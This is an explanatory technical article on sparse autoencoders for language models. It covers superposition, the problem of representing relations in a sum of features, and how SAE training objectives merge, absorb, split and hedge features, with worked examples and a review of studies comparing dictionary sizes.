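# Compositional and Relational Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features

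## Sparse autoencoders, features and the problem of order

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of parts, and researchers hope that each part will match something a person can name, such as a language or a type of legal citation. Two papers from 2023 set out the method for language models, and within a year OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million parts on GPT-4.

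A sum records which parts are present but not how they are arranged, however many parts it has. A list of active features can therefore include a dog, a man and a bite without showing who bit whom. This problem follows from a few definitions, but how much it affects real SAEs is partly an empirical question.

### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Layers also contain neurons, which each output one number per token. For a given token, the numbers in the residual stream at one layer, or the outputs of that layer's neurons, form an activation vector, or activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token, so each activation there is a point in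 512-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point.

Such a vector is hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model trained for the study, responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

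If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions in the space may be the right one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a weighted sum of "feature vectors", which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, each $v_i$ is a unit vector that represents a feature, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in $x$. "Sparse" means that most of the $a_i$ are zero for any given $x$.

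People hold the hypothesis with varying degrees of commitment. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a strong version in which a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. The problem of order matters most to people who hold this version, since a complete description would have to include the relations.

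Reading a coefficient back out of $x$ takes an inner product, which measures how far one arrow points along another:

$$\langle x, v_i \rangle = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \langle v_j, v_i \rangle$$

When the feature vectors are exactly perpendicular, the leftover term on the right is zero and the reading is exact. But a space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more than $n$ concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference.

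Superposition works only while few features are active at once. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, so that the inner product of any two is −0.5. Each feature is read by taking the inner product of its vector with the sum of the active vectors. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the right answer. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features are still identified, but at half their strength. If all three are active, the vectors sum to zero and so do all the readings.

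Superposition would also explain the messy neurons, because features that point in all directions will each involve many neurons. Another Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes the two ideas. Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about how networks store features. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition, in which a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four inputs A, B, C and D that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to both.

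In October and November 2026, several researchers questioned the premise that single neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately. In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Goodfire's essay by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), still classifies some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

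### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume that every activation is a sparse combination of unknown network features. Their goal is to learn, from the activations alone, a dictionary that contains a direction closely matching each feature. This requires recovering thousands of coefficients from perhaps 512 numbers, which is possible only because nearly all the coefficients are zero.

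An SAE attempts it with two steps. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

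Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of the list to zero. The decoder computes $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. This has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with $f_i$ in place of $a_i$, $d_i$ in place of $v_i$, and an added constant.

Papers in this area often use "feature" for both what the network represents and what the SAE learns. This makes it easy to overlook whether the two match, so it is safer to use separate terms. A feature is a concept that the network represents, usually as a direction. A latent is one learned unit of the SAE, with strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$. The set of all latent directions is the dictionary.

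Training minimises a loss with two terms, one for accuracy and one for sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty $S$ that grows as the list gets less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. For $\sigma$, both early papers used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For $S$, they used the L1 norm, which here equals the sum $\sum_i f_i$ because no $f_i$ is negative.

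L1 is easy to train with, but it penalizes how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it activates. Suppose an SAE has one latent and $x = a\,d$ exactly, with $d$ of length one. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and its minimum (for $a$ larger than $\lambda/2$) is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent's activation is always lower than the feature's true strength, an effect called shrinkage. Halving every $f_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$ also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, people usually fix the decoder directions at length one or weight each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its $d_i$.

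Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI team that trained the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

where $z$ is the list of latent strengths and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset that the decoder adds back. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. Sparsity is now something the researcher sets directly, and there is no shrinkage. The rule remains in use: *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, adopts it for the same reason.

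TopK gives every activation the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated the text. JumpReLU, the rule that Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose, gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$ instead:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\, H(z - \theta)$$

$H$ is a step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so a value below the threshold becomes zero and a value above it passes through unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, where the L0 norm counts the active latents, so each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss whatever its strength. The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually leaves the loss on any single activation unchanged. Averaged over many activations, though, a slightly higher $\theta$ switches off the few latent values that were just above it, which worsens the reconstruction a little and lowers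 the penalty by $\lambda$ for each one. The method estimates this trade-off from the values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU gave reconstructions at least as accurate as TopK's at equal sparsity, and people judged randomly chosen latents from the two about equally interpretable.

There is decent evidence that the latents mean something. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from sample texts, then predict from the description where the latent would fire. The predictions were much more accurate for latents than for neurons or for directions from older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank towards the later layers and was minimal in the last. They also swapped latent strengths between two sentences that differed in one person's name. This moved the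 model's answer towards the other sentence's answer with fewer edits than the main older method needed.

SAE reconstructions are less complete than their high scores make them appear. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE and measured how well the model still predicted text. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% corresponds to removing the activations entirely. Yet the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The reconstruction error also seemed to level off above zero as the team trained larger dictionaries. They suggest that the activations may contain plain noise, or "other kinds of structures" that a sparse sum does not fit. Neither possibility is evidence of relational structure in particular.

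Every version of the loss scores one activation at a time, based on how closely it is reconstructed and on the number or strength of active latents. No term measures how the active latents are related. Low loss does not guarantee sensible parts either. According to the same OpenAI paper, an infinitely wide dictionary that used one latent at a time could reconstruct everything by giving each possible activation its own entry, but it would be useless.

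### What a sum leaves out

Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the problem of order with a duck and a capybara. A network could represent a scene containing both by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, and the result would resemble each. Now put the duck on the capybara's back, and let a third vector stand for one animal sitting on another:

$$x = v_{\text{duck}} + v_{\text{on}} + v_{\text{capybara}}$$

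The scene with the capybara on the duck uses the same three vectors, and their sum is the same in any order, so the two scenes have the same representation. This representation is a bag of features, which records what is present but not which animal is on top.

In that example, the order could be missing from the network's activations, or only from the SAE's list of active latents. If the network stores only the plain sum, it cannot answer a question about which animal is on top, and no SAE, however wide, could recover the order. If the network does answer such questions correctly, its activations must differ somewhere between the two scenes. The difference may lie in further directions within one token's vector, or in a match between the vectors of two tokens. If it lies in a match between tokens, an SAE that processes each token separately has no single list of active latents in which the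 relation could appear.

This problem is not specific to SAEs. If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one clear function, a list of active neurons labelled "duck", "capybara" and "sits on" also doesn't show which animal is on top.

This criticism is much older than language models. Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed the representation of complex relations in 1961. The best-known version came in 1988 from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who were criticizing neural networks as a theory of the mind. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and they inferred from this that thoughts have parts that fill roles and can be swapped. A network whose state is just a set of active units represents the parts but not their roles. They concluded that such networks are inherently limited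 in expressing directed relations.

The standard reply is that a network can do more with vectors than add them. It can bind each item to its role first, and add afterwards. The simplest scheme in Wattenberg and Viégas's survey fixes two different matrices $A$ and $B$, one for each place in an ordered pair, and represents the pair $(x, y)$ as

$$r = Ax + By$$

Swapping the two items gives $Ay + Bx$, which is generally a different vector. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying the items instead. The outer product $xy^{T}$ is a table of every entry of $x$ times every entry of $y$, and swapping the items flips the table over its diagonal. With either scheme, a reader who knows an item's role (or, with the outer product, the other item) can recover the item, at least approximately.

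This seems to refute the claim that networks *cannot* represent relations, but it does not show that trained networks use any such scheme. We can find that out only by looking inside them. The scheme also does not restore the simple picture of a feature catalogue. The vector $Ax + By$ is still a sum of directions, so the linear representation hypothesis still holds literally, but each direction now stands for a concept in a role. Without knowing $A$ and $B$, we would learn less from a dictionary of those directions than we might expect.

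### Three meanings of "compositional"

Researchers ask whether SAE latents are compositional and mean quite different things by the word.

Researchers often ask whether each latent is an elementary concept or a mixture of several. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires on apostrophes and raises the probability the model assigns to a following "s". They also found two other apostrophe latents, one for contractions like "we'll" and one for those like "don't". One could call these three small concepts, or one concept mixed with three contexts. To decide, an experimenter needs some independent idea of what the network's features are.

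Latents may also behave unpredictably when concepts appear in new combinations. A latent for "red" might fire on common pairings such as "red car" and "red paint" but not on "red trombone". Inspecting the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal this failure, because those texts exclude the ones where it does not fire. To test for it, researchers can pair familiar concepts in ways missing from the SAE's training data and check whether the usual latents still fire.

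One can test whether the latents capture the relation between the duck and the capybara by swapping the animals' roles, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the active latents and their strengths differ in a way that shows which animal is on top.

A dictionary that meets one of these criteria may not meet another, and improving on one sometimes makes another worse. For example, a dictionary with one clean latent each for "duck", "capybara" and "sits on" would be an ideal set of elementary concepts and would still work for a duck on a trombone, but it could not distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck. Adding a latent for "duck on top of something" makes the relation visible, but that latent mixes an animal and a position. High interpretability scores, like those from 2023, show that latents have describable meanings, but they are weak evidence about how latents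 handle unfamiliar pairings and weaker evidence about whether they represent roles.

### The 2024 survey

Wattenberg and Viégas argue that the recent success in finding feature vectors is incomplete without an account of relational composition, meaning how, or whether, networks combine those vectors to represent relationships. They sort the proposed mechanisms by whether the binding uses matrices, tensors (the outer product is the basic case) or references from one token to another, and argue that feature-finding methods could go wrong on each. A dictionary might contain several "echo" directions for one concept in different roles, or it might miss some relational information altogether. They call the missed information "dark matter".

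They write that the arguments are "conjectural and often involve idealized settings". The central derivation assumes features that switch on independently and with equal probability, and a binding matrix chosen at random. They note that a transformer's attention layers, which move information between tokens, depart from these assumptions in several ways: nonlinear steps intervene, individual attention outputs have low rank (they can write to only a few directions), and the matrices are not guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal to one another or far from the identity, the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. They still think the mechanisms could be useful approximations where they are not literally correct. Most of the paper's closing pages describe experiments that could test their ideas, such as building each kind of binding artificially and running an SAE on the result, or looking for a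 single linear map that pairs up a dictionary's redundant entries. In their view, finding that networks show no relational composition at all would also be an important theoretical result.

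## Why the training objective merges concepts that occur together

An SAE's training loss depends on which concepts occur together. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" as two perpendicular directions, and both often appear in the same activation. An SAE can lower its loss by adding a latent for "red triangle", so that the separate latents for "red" and "triangle" no longer need to fire on red triangles. Demian Till made this argument in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong.

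### The saving from a merged latent

Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular vectors of length one. Both are present, at strength 1, in 20% of activations. Each occurs alone in 5%, and the remaining 70% contain neither. An SAE with one latent along $a$ and one along $b$ reconstructs all of these exactly. Now give it a third latent, also of length one, along

$$m = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

When both features are present, the activation is $a + b = \sqrt{2}\,m$. The merged latent can reconstruct it alone at strength √2, about 1.41, while the separate latents need strength 1 each, for a total of 2.

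| Activation | Probability | Total strength, two latents | Total strength, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 0.20 | 2 | 1.41 |
| $a$ alone | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ alone | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (expected L1)** | | **0.50** | **0.38** |
| **Average number of active latents** | | **0.5** | **0.3** |

Ignoring shrinkage, the reconstruction is exact with or without the third latent, so adding it only lowers the penalty. An ordinary one-layer encoder can produce this pattern. The merged latent computes $\text{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\,(a+b)\cdot x - \sqrt{2})$, which is √2 when both features are present and zero otherwise. The latent for $a$ computes $\text{ReLU}((a-b)\cdot x)$, which is 1 when $a$ is alone and zero when $b$ is also present, so it fires on only a fifth of the activations that contain $a$.

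The merged latent cannot take the place of either original. To write $b$ alone from $a$ and $m$, the SAE would need

$$b = \sqrt{2}\,m - a$$

but the coefficient of $a$ is negative, and latent strengths cannot go below zero. A dictionary containing only $a$ and $m$ would therefore reconstruct $b$ badly. Merging of this kind needs a spare latent.

The incentive to merge also exists with JumpReLU and TopK. JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents, so merging lowers it from 0.5λ to 0.3λ. Under TopK, a merged latent frees one of the $k$ slots, which another latent can use to reduce the error. Merging gives some benefit whenever two features occur together, even if they are uncorrelated, and correlation increases that benefit. If $a$ and $b$ each still occurred in 25% of activations but independently, both would be present in about 6%, and merging would reduce the penalty by less than a third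 as much.

A spare latent could instead represent a third feature that the dictionary lacks. At λ = 0.1, the merged latent lowers the average loss by about 0.011, while a latent for the missing feature would lower it by about 0.9 times that feature's probability. The merged latent therefore lowers the loss more whenever the missing feature occurs in fewer than about 1.2% of activations, and many specific concepts are much rarer than that.

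*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives the general argument. If an activation uses two latents that point in different directions, a third latent pointing straight at the activation can reconstruct it equally well with less total strength. With unlimited latents, this leads to one latent per activation, the useless dictionary that the OpenAI team warned about. Activations that lie on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share a latent, though, and the process stops once every remaining error is below a limit set by λ. Wider dictionaries will therefore keep producing more specific latents whether or not the model has more specific features.

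### Composed features in a toy network

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so researchers test the argument on artificial data. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used four features in two sets, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Each input contained one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally likely. A tiny network learned to compress the four features into two numbers and rebuild them. It stored the two colours as opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes as opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on those two numbers.

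The SAEs mostly learned combinations. When colour and shape always had the same strength, only one SAE out of five learned even a single true feature. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned clean combinations at nearly every learning rate and penalty weight that the researchers tried. Till's proposed extra penalty on latents whose directions are not perpendicular did not help, because the four combination directions are spaced exactly like the four true ones, rotated by 45 degrees.

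This setup favours merging because two colours and two shapes make four features and four combinations, so four latents can cover every combination, one each. Ten colours and ten shapes would make 20 features but 100 combinations. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features as the sets of colours and shapes grow and each combination becomes rare, but they did not test this.

They also reported that the problem largely persisted when 75% of inputs contained a single feature. More SAEs found the true features in that setting, but not reliably. The L1 penalty probably cannot explain why the problem persisted. If the network stores the features as before, a dictionary of combinations needs a total activation of √2, about 1.41, for any input whose features have strength 1, whether it contains one feature or two. A dictionary of true features needs 1 for a single feature and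 2 for a pair, which averages 1.25 when a quarter of inputs are pairs. The true features therefore have the lower L1 penalty in that setting, so the SAEs that still learned combinations probably got stuck in a worse solution.

### When one concept implies another

If $b$ never occurs without $a$ in the worked example, just as the word "short" always starts with S, then the one activation that $a$ and $m$ could not reconstruct disappears, and merging no longer needs a third latent. The SAE can keep a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short", and use a "short" latent whose direction includes the "starts with S" direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption.

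One toy experiment used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 fired with probability 0.25 and the others with probability 0.05. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them exactly. When feature 1 instead fired only alongside feature 0, still at an overall rate of 5%, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned a direction combining both features. The two independent features were unaffected.

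They also proved that absorption lowers the penalty. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and let the child's latent direction be $f_1 + \delta f_0$. The reconstruction stays exact for every δ, while the expected L1 is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{parent alone}}$$

With the toy model's probabilities, this falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer than one, so its strength is penalized less than it would be in an SAE with unit-length directions. Correcting for that gives 0.27, so the objective still favors absorption. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof compares solutions within one family and does not show that the best dictionary overall must absorb. Dorrell's more general result is that no optimal solution for an idealized L1 dictionary contains a latent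 that fires only while another latent is active.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let feature 1 fire without feature 0 in 5% of its occurrences, the latent for feature 0 still fired when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

The same pattern appears in a real model. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a second latent fires instead. Compared with the first latent, the second has a direction that contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction (found by a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations). But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the second latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S when asked for the word's first letter. Removing the latent's "starts with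 S" component first eliminated this effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Average rates on the first-letter task reached about 35% and rose with wider and sparser dictionaries. They consider their measure conservative because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed concept. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, since the measure depends on hand-set thresholds and Chanin and colleagues did not estimate its false-positive rate.

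### Feature splitting

Researchers noticed feature splitting before absorption. In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several narrower latents in a larger one. In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, for example, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a lowercase l.

Splitting differs from absorption because its narrower latents cover the concept in a way that a person can follow. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the difference in terms of sets. In splitting, the inputs that activate the broad latent are roughly the union of the inputs that activate the narrow ones, with little overlap. In absorption, the broad latent remains but does not activate on part of a narrower concept that it should include. Someone who knows about both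 L latents can combine them to recover the broad concept, but someone looking at the "starts with S" latent has no reason to suspect that it misses "short". Merging differs from both because neither concept has to contain the other. For example, some triangles are not red, and some red things are not triangles.

Splitting can still hide a general category that the model uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no single latent for punctuation in general.

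A larger dictionary can split a latent into narrower ones even when the data contains no finer concepts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features was two. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalty weights.

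Dorrell's check on a real SAE also supports this. Among 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small, none fired only when another did, as long as the text resembled the SAE's training data. Such pairs did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on code. In French text, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for words like "as" was. Many concepts in ordinary English imply other concepts, so the lack of such pairs on familiar text reflects the SAE's training more than how GPT-2 organizes its concepts.

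### Too few latents, or too few active ones

The original argument doesn't cover SAEs with too few latents to give each feature its own, which is probably the normal case for language models. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with one latent on data with two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more frequent one. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent combined them, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. They call this mixing feature hedging.

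In that experiment, the first feature occurred alone in 20% of activations and with the second in 5%. A latent that points exactly along the first feature captures none of the second, so its average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the latent about 13 degrees towards the second adds a small error in the 20% and removes a larger one in the 5%, which lowers the average to 0.038. The calculated share of the second feature is then 0.24 of the first's, which matches the experiment. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. In the paper's experiments, hedging also happened with negatively correlated features, and the latent then picked up a negative amount of the second feature.

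With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly, although they were still correlated and the penalty was low. So correlation alone is not enough to cause merging. This fits the worked example, where merging needed a third latent because each feature sometimes occurred alone. It also fits the main toy experiment of Anders and colleagues, where features never occurred alone and four latents were enough for all the combinations.

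To look for hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had represented part of the new latents' concepts, they should have lost that part. The old latents did lose it, far more in small dictionaries than in large ones, and the effect was still above zero at about 65,000 latents, the largest size tested. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to represent CSS links in web pages, and the old latent that changed most represented the HTML attribute used in those links.

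Widening the dictionary thus reduces hedging but increases absorption. The number of active latents also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model in which two of five features were active on average. When they started an SAE at the correct solution but let it use only 1.8 latents on average, training moved it away from that solution and mixed pieces of correlated features into its latents.

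In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to five active latents reached a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features scored 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers usually compare SAEs, including JumpReLU and TopK, by reconstruction error at equal sparsity. When the limit is too tight, that comparison ranks a wrong dictionary above the right one. Allowing too many active latents also caused latents to mix features, but many stayed correct.

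Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs with about 200 active latents per token were best at detecting labelled concepts, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100. This evidence is indirect because being better at detecting concepts that people chose doesn't show that an SAE better matches the model's own features.

### Is the combination a unit for the model?

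However, a frequent combination might be a real unit for the model. A language model probably represents "New York" as more than "new" plus "York". Anders and colleagues themselves accept that when every input is a pair, as in their main experiment, pairs may be the more natural description of the data.

Networks also merge features on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks without enough space for several correlated features collapsed them into their principal component, the direction along which they vary most. An SAE that learns the merged direction from such a network has described it correctly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that networks can arrange correlated features so that the overlap between them strengthens each signal. Shi and colleagues conclude that calling a merged latent an error requires a statement of what the SAE was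 supposed to recover and evidence about the model's own representation. The toy experiments supply both by construction, but for a language model, researchers have to get the evidence some other way.

One test is whether the activations contain anything specific to the combination. Collect the average activation for texts with neither concept, with $a$ only, with $b$ only and with both, and compute

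$$\mu_{ab} - \mu_a - \mu_b + \mu_0$$

If the model just adds the two features, subtracting their separate contributions leaves almost nothing, and the merged latent reflects only that the concepts occur together in the data. If something is left over, the model represents the combination separately in some way, but the remainder doesn't show that later layers use that representation.

Determining whether a model uses concepts $a$ and $b$ separately or as a unit requires intervening on the model, by removing only the $a$ component from activations that contain both. If the model uses them separately, it should then behave as though only $b$ were present. If it treats the combination as a unit, behaviour that depends on the combination should break in a way that the loss of $a$ does not explain.

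The "short" experiment comes close to this. It suggests that the model reads "starts with S" from the same direction in "short" as in other words, and that the gap in the general latent therefore comes from the SAE, but it covers only one latent in one dictionary. For splitting, Makelov and colleagues found that at least ten latents in a GPT-2 small dictionary shared a single two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents have different effects on the model. A meta-SAE, which is a second SAE that breaks a latent's direction into simpler parts, does not replace these tests, because it analyses the dictionary without intervening on the model.

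## Whether larger dictionaries recover the separate concepts

Bricken and colleagues (2023) suggested that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's true features. Two groups compared SAEs of many sizes and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that latents in large dictionaries are often mixtures of latents from smaller ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that many latents in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. They argue that mixtures break up into elementary concepts as dictionaries grow.

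### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (none of its units can be divided into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving latents from one SAE into another, a method called stitching. The paper uses eight SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger SAE reduces a smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had some version of the latent, and the same information is now counted twice.

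Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent from the larger dictionary tended to reduce the error if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE reconstructs text containing that phrase noticeably worse than other text.

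The remaining latents in a larger SAE overlap with latents in the smaller one, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in groups after adding the new latents. This converted each SAE into the next size up, from 768 to 12,288 latents, and the error fell on average at each step. Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, as Peng and colleagues also expect. But some of the swapped latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, a pattern that feature merging produces and feature splitting doesn't. For example, a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

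### Taking latents apart with a second SAE

To test whether the latents of a large SAE are mixtures, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction, and it explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for the "Rugby" latent included sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. Replacing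 each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from an ordinary SAE, then retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and advises choosing the size that suits the task. The paper leaves open whether canonical units exist at all. Its stated limitations are that it covers only two language models and no very large SAEs.

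There is good evidence that the latents have shared parts, but those parts leave almost half of the variance in the directions unexplained, and some of the remainder may be specific to each concept. For example, the direction for Einstein could combine "scientist" and "German" with a component that belongs only to Einstein. Giving Einstein a separate latent would then be a sensible use of a latent, even though part of its direction decomposes.

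### Penalising latents that come apart

A meta-SAE can also serve as a training signal. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a main SAE and a small meta-SAE in alternation, and penalises the main SAE for every latent that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. With $d_i$ as the direction of latent $i$ and $\hat{d}_i$ as the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, the penalty is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

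The penalty on a latent is close to 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs its direction well and close to 0 when it reconstructs it poorly, and $\sigma$ sets how sharply the penalty falls as reconstruction gets worse. The main SAE's loss includes the average penalty over all latents. The main SAE trains for ten steps against a frozen meta-SAE, and then the meta-SAE trains for five steps on the new directions.

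Levinson tried nine settings of the penalty on GPT-2 large SAEs with 20,480 latents and picked the best. Compared with an ordinary SAE, the average correlation between the on/off patterns of two latents fell by 7.5%, and the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The mean interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, or 7.6%. This score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results on Gemma 2 9B are tentative because the SAEs had not finished training when Levinson compared the settings. Interpretability improved by 8.6% at the same setting, but the changes in correlation were small and mixed.

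These gains are small. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. The reduction in correlation may also be smaller than it looks. The average correlation was 0.00227 in the baseline SAE and about 0.00210 in the new one, but it was about 0.00215 across four other ordinary SAEs. If Levinson measured all of them the same way, the reduction compared with a typical ordinary SAE is only about 2%.

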